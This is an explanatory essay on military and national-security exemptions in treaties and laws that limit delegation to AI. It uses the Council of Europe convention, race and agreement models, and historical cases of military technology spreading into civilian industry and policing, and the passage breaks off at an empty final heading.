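# Military and national-security exemptions in limits on AI delegation

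## What a military exemption is, and why limits on AI delegation have one

A military exemption is a clause that excludes armed forces, and often intelligence services, from the scope of a law or agreement. Laws and agreements on artificial intelligence commonly contain one. The clause may be only a sentence long, but it means that rules for ministries, banks and hospitals do not apply to the armed forces.

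The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, included a military exemption in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. If a public hospital uses software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, Article 8 requires a state that has joined the treaty to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for that system (Council of Europe, 2024). The hospital is covered because Article 3 applies to public authorities, a term that the treaty's Explanatory Report defines as any public-law body at any level (Council of Europe, 2024). If the same state's army uses software to pick out and rank targets, the state has no obligations under the convention for that software, because Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence".

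AI delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system so that people no longer handle it themselves. Delegation can be partial. A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a person who still decides, while an autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A limit on delegation is a law, treaty or pledge that keeps some decisions with people or sets conditions on handing them over.

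An exemption, which lawyers also call a carve-out or an exclusion, takes a user, purpose, object or activity out of a rule's scope. A blanket exemption covers everything related to the military or national security, without conditions. Unlike a derogation, which is a declared, temporary suspension of a legal duty in an emergency, an exemption also applies in peacetime and needs no declaration.

A holdout is an actor that a limit does not bind, either because it refused to join or because the text exempts it. The Council of Europe convention has both kinds. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Israel and Japan, helped negotiate it, but none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). China's army is therefore a holdout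 because China had no part in the treaty, while the army of a state that joins is a holdout because of Article 3(4), though the difference may matter little to a rival military.

### The worry behind the limits

The usual reason for keeping people in charge of a decision is that the machine might get it wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives another, which would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked.

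Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems cannot run without people. A firm needs workers, whose wages become the demand for what firms sell. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and has to keep enough of them willing. Once AI does this work more cheaply, firms and governments no longer need people and lose that reason to keep them content. The explicit controls weaken too, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers and officials who keep people in the loop lose ground to those who do not. The end point could be a population that can no longer command resources or influence outcomes,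 which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues trace three ways that states depend on their people: through taxes, the legal system and the security apparatus, which includes police, intelligence services and the military. The security apparatus restrains a government in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the population from which it recruits its forces, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Automation weakens both checks, and it adds surveillance that could let a state predict and stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government. The nearest precedent they offer is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, depends less on its citizens, and tends to answer to them less.

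They also explain why states would automate anyway. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI systems, and the advantage of moving first is particularly strong in military applications. They quote MacInnes and co-authors, who write that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it benefits people.

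Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss exemption clauses, but their argument can be used both for and against them. Against an exemption, it suggests that the armed forces are one of the places where human participation matters most, because soldiers can refuse orders, and that limits on civilian uses such as hospital software do not preserve that ability. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the loss of human influence would stay within the military, because people who gain power through one system can use it to reduce human influence in another.

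One argument for an exemption starts from a concession by Kulveit and colleagues that limits on AI work much less well if few countries adopt them. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI and others do not, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose populations have the least say. The same reasoning applies to armies, since a state that limits its own forces while its rivals do not may lose influence without preserving much human control worldwide. If an exemption is what persuades rivals to accept the civilian part of a limit, it could be justified. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps".

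This argument rests on mechanisms and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions where the tipping points lie and how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power little by little. A reader who doubts that assumption will see less urgency in limits on delegation generally, and so less harm in exempting anyone from them. This doubt weakens the point about soldiers who can refuse orders less than the rest of the argument, because that point requires only automated forces, not an automated economy.

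### How common the clauses are, and how they read

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task) in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. Their data run to 30 July 2026. They write that statutes "frequently" carve defence and national security out of AI frameworks, that the EU's AI Act is the clearest case, and that comparable carve-outs "recur across the sample". They do not count these carve-outs. They left defence and national-security instruments out of their dataset, reasoning that governments often do not publish them and that any count would be incomplete.

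The table compares the wording of the Council of Europe convention, the EU's exclusion, and the newest American instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed that one-page pledge on 29 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

| Instrument | Force | What falls outside | Conditions |
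|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Treaty, for states that join | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", if the state so chooses | Consistency with international law, including human rights law, and respect for democratic institutions and processes |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | Treaty, for states that join | "Matters relating to national defence" | None |
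| EU AI Act (2024), as Schwab and colleagues summarise it | Binding EU law | Systems on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | The purpose must be exclusive |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No military clause among its four commitments | Not applicable |

The accord shows that a limit can leave out armed forces without any exemption. Its signatories addressed it to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. Armies are not parties to the accord, so they made none of these promises. A drafter who searches only for "military" or "defence" will miss this kind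 of gap, and has to check who the duties apply to.

The two Council of Europe clauses work differently. Article 3(4) excludes national defence for every party. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to its national-security activities but may choose to, and the text presumes that those activities comply with other international law either way. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, which helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation, says that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the applicable treaties so require, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. This applies whether a government agency or a private company carries them out.

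The same report narrows the security clause in two further ways. A dual-use system, which has both military or security uses and civilian ones, stays under the convention for its civilian uses. Regular police work, including work against threats to public security, also stays under the convention "if and insofar as" national security is not at stake.

Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI sets real but modest conditions. They refer a state back to duties it already owes under instruments such as the European Convention on Human Rights, and add no new check on what it delegates. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", but that label fits Article 3(4) better.

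The convention treats parts of the security apparatus differently. It exempts the military, lets governments exempt intelligence work, and covers policing unless the government can show that national security is at stake. The security scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear most in *Gradual Disempowerment*, software that anticipates protest and shuts it down, could count as either policing or national security, depending largely on how the government classified the protest.

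An exemption also matters only as much as the limit it applies to. Schwab and colleagues found that just 22 percent of the provisions they collected are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Where civilian rules are only guidance, exempting the army from them changes little, so a campaign against the exemption would have the wrong target.

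### The reasons for exempting armed forces

The convention's defence clause comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. That is the drafters' stated reason for the clause, and it has nothing to do with AI. The broader idea is sovereignty, under which states give international bodies no say in their defence. This legal reason does not carry over to domestic law, because a national parliament has authority over its own army. A government that wants an exemption in a national statute needs a different argument.

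American officials have recently applied the sovereignty argument well beyond defence. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty" at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

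Another reason is that armies already have their own law. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war, including whom soldiers may attack and what precautions they must take to spare civilians. Supporters of exemptions argue, with some justification, that it suits armies better than rules written for hospitals and banks. A right to contest an automated decision, for example, would be of little use to an enemy tank crew, though it helps a loan applicant. The convention's drafters made a more general form of this argument when they noted that the defence exemption does not put military AI beyond international law. But the law of armed conflict mostly governs what an attack may do. It has no express rule that a person must choose the target, and lawyers dispute whether it implies one. So a state can point to it in good faith without settling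 whether that choice may be delegated to AI.

The most practical argument for an exemption is secrecy. Rules on AI tend to work through documents, audits and incident reports, and an army that complied in public would reveal to its enemies what its systems can do and where they fail. But Schwab and colleagues point out that when governments govern defence AI through unpublished instruments, outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule at all. Secrecy is a good reason to use inspectors with security clearance or a closed parliamentary committee, but a poor reason to have no inspectors.

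Another argument for exemptions is that states would not sign without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the convention's exclusions "necessary to satisfy multiple nations", but this is a journalist's interpretation, not a statement by any of those nations. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because a government that wants an exemption has an incentive to threaten to leave without one, even if it would stay. An exemption also does not guarantee lasting support for global AI governance. The United States helped to negotiate a text that excludes defence and lets states choose whether to cover national security, and within two years its officials were rejecting global governance of AI altogether.

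Opponents objected to the clauses while both European texts were still under negotiation. In September 2023, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots warned that systems the EU meant to ban as unacceptably dangerous could be reintroduced in the name of national security. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) summarizes their argument. Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) likewise counts the EU's exclusion of purely military systems among the gaps lawmakers should close.

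Fanucci and Connolly asked for no blanket exemptions, and for risk and impact assessments of military and security systems before deployment and throughout their use. States can answer the first demand with the reasons above. The second is harder to refuse on those grounds, because an army can assess a system without publishing the result, submitting to a foreign body, or giving up the law of armed conflict as its standard. The convention's defence clause does not require even this kind of internal assessment.

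## Working out whether an exempt military undermines the civilian limit

A military exemption permits whatever the armed forces then delegate to AI, and a drafter can at least begin to list those uses. The exemption may also weaken the limit on civilian use. If a bigger civilian AI industry makes an army stronger, a government has a military reason to let its banks and factories break the limit, even though the exemption covers neither. Whether that happens depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well, but a drafter can still identify them and work out which clauses change them.

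### The argument, step by step

Two neighbouring countries can both get richer, but governments value military strength mostly by comparison with a rival's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. Under this formula, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, even though it has lost no capability of its own.

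Armies also have a particular reason to take people out of decisions, which is speed. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists faster decisions among the likely military uses of AI, alongside targeting and cyber operations. If one side's software answers an attack in seconds and the other side waits for an officer to decide, the second side is at a disadvantage. Arda warns that the need to keep pace with adversaries could drastically reduce human control. The rest of the argument does not depend entirely on that forecast, because an army can gain from civilian AI without automating any decision to fire.

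The military and the civilian economy are connected through supply. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how armed forces adopted electricity and concluded that a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They mainly compare Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg, German forces had access to detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe found that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which need a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness probably does not explain the gap in electricity. They acknowledge that one historical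 case is limited evidence.

AI may make the dependence stronger. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI as unusually small, so that armies can easily repurpose civilian advances. The paper also describes an effect in the other direction, since governments that see civilian research as a security matter may restrict it, for example with publication blackouts or travel limits on researchers. Such restrictions control who learns about AI but do little to keep decisions with people.

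If these steps hold, restraint in the civilian economy weakens the military. A country that keeps people in charge of lending, factory scheduling and software development may have a smaller AI industry, and its army has to buy from that industry. The exemption matters because it leaves the army free to use everything the industry makes. Extending the limit to the army would reduce the military value of breaking the civilian limit but not remove it. Ding and Dafoe stress that general-purpose technologies also raise industrial output, and more productive arms factories would help even an army that used no AI itself.

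This reasoning already appears in disputes over civilian rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects the view that a government should avoid rules that slow its own most advanced AI and try to slow its competitors'. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments profess support for responsible AI while deferring concrete constraints. The article questions whether the sacrifice brings significant security gains. Even if it does not, a government need only believe that it does to act on that belief.

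### A worked game

In this example, two rival states have both accepted a limit on delegation that covers firms and civilian agencies but exempts the armed forces. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state. A state that breaks the civilian limit, perhaps by not enforcing it against its own firms, gains 2 commercially but incurs a penalty of 4, such as lost access to the other state's market. It ends with 10 + 2 − 4 = 8, so it does better to keep the limit. But if its larger civilian AI industry also gives its exempt military a gain worth 3, the state ends with 10 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 11 and does better to break the limit, even though the civilian rules have not changed.

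The limit holds as long as the penalty exceeds the commercial and military gains combined. With the other numbers unchanged, it holds again if the penalty rises above 5 or the military gain falls below 2.

| Case | Commercial gain | Military gain | Penalty | Total after breaking | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian industry adds nothing to the army | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
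| Exempt army gains from civilian industry | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | No |
| Same army, heavier penalty | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Narrower exemption | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Penalty of 6, but inspectors find half of breaches | 2 | 3 | 3 on average | 12 | No |

Sanctions clauses set the size of the penalty, but inspection and reporting clauses matter as much, because a state is penalised only if someone discovers the breach. A penalty of 6 protects this limit only if the chance of discovery is above five in six, and a penalty of 10 only if it is above one in two. The exemption can lower that chance. If a government can label a commercial data centre as military and turn inspectors away, the exemption both raises the military gain and cuts the expected penalty.

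The military gain depends on the clauses that draw the exemption's boundary. A text can keep dual-use systems under the limit for their civilian uses, as the Council of Europe convention does, forbid the army to buy from firms that broke the limit, or attach conditions to military use. A blanket exemption leaves the military gain at its largest. Trade clauses under which members refuse products made in breach of the limit would reduce the commercial gain, the 2 in the game.

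The calculation so far assumes that the rival does nothing. Suppose instead that a state that keeps the limit while its rival breaks it falls to 4, because its army now faces a stronger one, and that both end at 6 if both break it. Each state then does better by breaking the limit, whether its rival keeps it (11 against 10) or breaks it (6 against 4), but both end at 6 when they could have had 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A quick response can remove the incentive to break the limit. If a state that breaks it gets 11 only until the rival responds and 6 afterwards, it does better to keep the limit when the rival can respond before four-fifths of the period has passed.

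### What published race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

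When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster. Cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety cuts. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. The same cut adds ε/n to the team's risk of causing a disaster, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions once µ reaches en. With two teams and µ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives full safety, but raising it to 1 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance is 80 percent.

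The model does not include armed forces, but its enmity term could represent their effect. If two countries' firms compete at an enmity of 0.5 and their armed forces at an enmity of 1, a race that was safe as a commercial contest becomes dangerous when governments start to see it as a source of military power. A civilian limit that exempts the military does not lower that enmity.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) more directly addresses the problem of keeping an agreement. Two countries consider pausing their most advanced AI work. If both pause, each gets 2.5, and if both advance, each gets 1.0. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the game above. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it and cost no more than each country gains from cooperating.

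In Gan's example, a country has 12 months to answer a secret advance before its rival catches up. Deterrence needs about a 32 percent chance of discovery within that time, which requires 0.032 findings a month. Given what monitoring costs, neither country would pay for more than 0.056 a month. The agreement is therefore possible at the start, but computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat can catch up faster. By month 18.9, the time to respond has shrunk to about 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth. If the countries start with equal computing power, a follower six months behind catches up so fast that the agreement never works.

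Gan's formula can also illustrate the effect of an exempt military, although Gan does not apply it to one. Suppose a secret advance brought an extra military gain of 1, raising the payoff from cheating from 3.2 to 4.2. The required chance of discovery would rise from 32 to 53 percent, and the required monitoring to 0.063 findings a month, above the 0.056 that the countries would fund. The agreement would fail on its first day, as it would for any extra gain above about 0.7. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values behind them, so the calculation shows only how sensitive such an agreement can be to a modest military gain.

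The models differ on whether danger restrains a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe might be, because they would lose too much by coming second. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin*. They model two firms, but note that the model may also fit states such as the United States and China. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too, and if each can immediately see the other stop, the race ends at a definite point.

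That result depends on trust and on quick information. If news of a stop travels slowly, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a type that never stops, neither firm stops in any outcome. An exempt army could easily look like that type to a foreign government, since its own country's law does not require it to stop and secrecy hides whether it has. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

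In a two-team example by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster at the highest enmity rises from one half to two thirds when the teams learn each other's capabilities. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, knowing whether a rival has kept its word helps, but knowing how strong it is does not. This suggests that reports on military AI should cover whether the army meets the conditions of its exemption and leave out how well its systems perform. Such reports would also be easier to reconcile with military secrecy.

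### Objections

Commanders may not want as much automation as the argument assumes. They answer for what their units do, and they value control and reliable equipment. There is some historical support for this objection. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but, according to Ding and Dafoe, took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. A similar delay could preserve the limit in the worked game. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a military gain of 3 that arrives after fifteen years is worth about 1.4 today, which is below the threshold of 2. Any delay longer than about eight years would bring the gain below that threshold.

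But the navy's reluctance gave way under the First World War, several acts of Congress and a series of presidential orders, so caution in peacetime is weak evidence about wartime. Ding and Dafoe also expect the larger effects of AI to come from areas such as logistics, communications and intelligence, where a commander gives up less control than with an autonomous weapon. It would help settle the matter to know how long a new civilian model takes to reach military units, and whether written rules, such as the revised American targeting doctrine, keep people in decisions under the pressure of war.

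Another objection is that defence is a small part of most economies. If the exemption lets through only defence work, the limit still covers most work, and people keep most of the economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. This is a sound estimate of what the exemption lets through directly, but it leaves out soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

The size of the defence sector is a misleading estimate of the military gain, because a small army alongside a large civilian industry is likely to depend on that industry more. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor whom Ding and Dafoe quote, wrote in 1896 that Americans had invested many times more in electrical research and companies than in all of the navy's ships. He also complained that most of the navy's skilled electricians left for civilian jobs. A better estimate would consider how much of an army's AI comes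 from civilian suppliers and how much weaker the army would be if those suppliers grew more slowly. Both are hard for outsiders to find out.

The worked game can also show when a state will sign only with an exemption. Without an agreement each state ends at 6, the same as when both break the limit. If a state would lose 5 by having its army covered, a treaty without an exemption leaves it at 10 − 5 = 5, so it stays out. With the exemption it gets 10 and joins. If it would lose only 3, it ends at 7 without the exemption and would sign anyway. The loss should be smaller when the treaty also covers the rival's army, since neither side then falls behind the other. It stays large when a strong military outside the treaty remains unrestricted.

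The state that joined because of the exemption may still break the civilian limit. If the penalty is only 4, it still ends at 11 after breaking the limit, so the exemption needs a stronger penalty or a tighter boundary alongside it.

Supporters of exemptions can cite narrow treaties that succeeded where broad ones might not have, but these precedents favour narrow drafting more than they favour exempting armies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which restricted only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 banned the acquisition of nuclear weapons but left civilian production of nuclear material open, subject to inspection. Both treaties restricted the military use and left the civilian one free, whereas a limit on civilian delegation with a military exemption does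 the reverse.

The best evidence on participation would be how governments respond when negotiators narrow an exemption. The effect of an exemption also depends on which states want it. Exempting a country with no serious military rival probably weakens the limit very little, while exempting two leading rivals could undermine it entirely.

The remaining objection accepts the argument but would deal with the military in a separate agreement, because two governments might find it easier to agree on limits for two armies than to police thousands of firms. The civilian text could then exempt the military. Having few parties does help. In the basic version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams always means less danger, and Gan expects a pause to be easier to agree between two leading powers for the same reason.

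Vaynman and Volpe show why small numbers may not be enough. They examined how easily outsiders can tell the military form of twenty-four technologies from the civilian form, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Battleships were easy to recognise by their heavy guns and armour, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to recognise. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on them, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian technology.

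Vaynman and Volpe expect two problems with AI. A military model may look like a civilian one, and states will hesitate to let others inspect software that is used in so many other things. Firms are numerous, but a government can demand records from each of them, while an army answers only to its own government.

They suggest limiting what armies do rather than what armies own. Other states can then observe the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it, although they can respond only after the damage is done. A separate military agreement therefore depends on finding some use of AI that outsiders can recognise when it happens. If negotiators find one, the agreement could reduce the military gain enough for the civilian limit to hold despite its exemption. Otherwise, they have to protect the limit through the penalties and the boundary of the exemption in the civilian text.

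## What the record shows about military adoption spreading to civilian life

The worked game treated civilian industry as the army's supplier, but the army can also influence civilian life. A military exemption could therefore weaken the civilian limit even if every government enforced that limit faithfully. An army that automates freely may fund research that firms build on, develop technology that they later adopt, or accustom its suppliers and the police to its ways of working. Evidence that military research spending spreads to industry does not show that military practices spread too, because an industry can receive more research money without handing any more decisions to machines.

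### Research money

The most careful evidence concerns spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether government research funding, especially defence funding, replaces firms' own research spending or adds to it. If an industry has a fixed number of specialised engineers, a defence contract may take them away from commercial projects. But defence money can also pay for a laboratory that the firm then uses for civilian work, or produce knowledge that other firms pick up.

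Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's defence research spending from changes in the national defence budget and the industry's fixed share of it. American military research spending rose under President Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the September 2001 attacks, for reasons that had little to do with any one industry's prospects. These swings affected aerospace far more than textiles. The data cover 26 industries in mostly rich OECD countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

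On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led firms to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. In the American aerospace industry, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in an estimated $1.9 billion of private research. The effect also crossed borders. More government-funded research in the American chemical industry, for example, raised private research in the German one. The benefit to productivity was small. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which added an estimated 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

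This is good evidence that defence spending leads to private spending in the same industry, but it does not show what firms used the research for. The figure is also hard to apply to AI, where private money dominates. If firms and the government spend equal amounts, the estimate means that an extra public dollar brings in about 50 cents of private money. If firms spend twenty times as much as the government, it means that an extra public dollar brings in about ten private ones, which is hard to believe. A shortage of engineers also makes it more likely that military AI projects would displace commercial ones. A drafter can expect some effect on civilian AI research but has no reliable estimate of its size.

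### Wartime inventions

The Second World War provides stronger evidence that technology itself spreads. Before the war the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945 a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Its projects included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early electronic computing.

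In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used the agency's contracts and patent counts to compare counties and fields of technology where it had paid for a large share of the 1940s patents with those where it had paid for none. The two groups followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, produced ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

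This growth came from other firms moving in and new ones starting up, not from the firms and inventors who had worked for the agency. It benefited from later federal money but did not depend on it. American invention as a whole also shifted towards electronics and communications. Five years of military demand therefore changed what civilian inventors worked on for at least a generation. If military AI had a similar effect, ending an exemption after a war would not undo it.

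Most patented inventions, though, do not take a decision away from anyone. Wartime research funding was also exceptionally high. At the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent decades. An ordinary defence budget might have a much weaker effect.

### The Air Force and the machine tool

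The closest historical case of a military pushing automation into factories is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. Machinists had previously guided such tools by hand. Historian David Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) describes how the US Air Force created a market for the new tools.

In 1949 John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, persuaded the Air Force to pay for a machine tool that followed calculated instructions. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had one working three years later, but industry showed little interest. By 1953 only one toolmaker had invested its own money. In 1955 the technology's promoters managed to change the specifications in the Air Force's budget for stockpiling machine tools to cover numerically controlled machines instead of an older type that traced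 a template. The Air Force agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories, and to pay the contractors while they learned to use them. The military spent at least $62 million on the technology in ten years, and the machine tool industry increased its research spending eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

The Air Force also pushed for a common programming language, APT, so that different contractors could make the same parts. Aircraft companies already had simpler languages and resisted at first, but their senior managers enforced APT because they wanted military contracts. Smaller firms that could not afford the computers and programmers APT required lost access to military work. Noble argues that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

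In 1946 and 1947 General Electric and a few smaller firms developed another way to automate the same machines, called "record-playback". A machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine could then repeat the part automatically, but the machinist still decided how to make it. Potential buyers at demonstrations took little interest, and one asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A 1968 British survey that Noble cites found that machinists kept both their pay and their control of the work only where factories used record-playback or a similarly simple system.

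Noble's account shows that technology spread, and that practices also spread among the Air Force's contractors. It does not establish that the Air Force caused factories to take decisions away from machinists. Noble himself says record-playback also failed because it could not make the most complex aircraft parts and because managers wanted control of the shop floor after years of strikes. Military money may only have sped up a choice that large firms would have made anyway.

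Noble's sources also call for some caution. In *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011, a reissue), he writes that the Air Force's records had been destroyed before he began, and that he meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement. The Society for the History of Technology describes the book's reception as "distinctly polarized".

Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, agree that the Air Force's requirements made the early machine tools extremely precise and very expensive. Few factories outside the aircraft industry bought them. Japanese toolmakers designed the first versions for wide commercial use in the late 1960s, with support from their trade ministry. They left out costly sensors and accepted less precision to suit Japan's small and medium-sized manufacturers. By 1981 Japan had more than 60 percent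 of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and the United States had about 10 percent.

A military can pay for a form of automation without controlling when or how it spreads. The first Air Force contract for automated machine tools came about twenty years before a foreign civilian industry made them affordable for ordinary factories. Boustan and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2010 the industries most exposed to these machines became more productive and cut production jobs, mostly among non-union workers.

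The Air Force's machines stood in private factories and could make civilian parts, so drafters of an exemption for military systems have to decide whether such machines remain exempt when their owners use them for commercial orders. EU-funded defence projects with civilian uses pose the same problem today.

### Surplus equipment and the police

Police forces do not supply the army, so they offer a test of whether military practices reach other parts of the state. Since the 1990s the US Department of Defense has given local police surplus equipment worth billions of dollars through the 1033 Program. Two studies published in 2017 concluded that the equipment reduced crime. The Justice Department cited them that year when the Trump administration again allowed police to receive some types of equipment that the Obama administration had prohibited.

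Both studies used data from 2014 that grouped equipment by county, although individual police agencies receive it. If crime fell in a city while its suburbs received armoured vehicles, the county totals would make it look as if the vehicles had reduced crime. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (Gunderson and colleagues, 2021) used more detailed audit records and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime. In 2020, Tom Clark, a political scientist at Emory University, called the episode "a cautionary tale about the importance of oversight".

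The political scientist Kenneth Lowande found another fault in the data. The government's database lists only what each agency holds at a given moment, so reconstructing earlier years from a single list misses equipment that agencies no longer have. Lowande tracked individual items through 22 versions of the database and found that agencies returned or destroyed about one in five weapons within five years. He also studied an Obama-era order to return some weapons and vehicles, which exempted certain places for arbitrary reasons. According to Mummolo's *Re-evaluating police militarization*, agencies that lost equipment saw no discernible change in crime, assaults on officers or officer deaths.

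The evidence against the programme has data problems too. The Monkey Cage's *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent?* (2017) reports that, across the counties of four states, police with more military equipment killed more civilians, after allowing for differences in income, population, violent crime and drug use. But the study used the same transfer records, and Lowande says their faults also affect studies of police violence, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020).

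The programme shows that equipment spreads when a government decides to pass it on. Its effect on police behaviour remains uncertain, and these studies did not examine whether officers began to make decisions as soldiers do. For people drafting limits on AI, the failure of the data is more useful than either set of findings. Ordinary policing usually stays under a civilian limit, as in the Council of Europe convention. If an army gave its old targeting or surveillance software to the police, the limit would still apply, but nobody could enforce it without knowing which agency held which system.

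### Which way AI is moving

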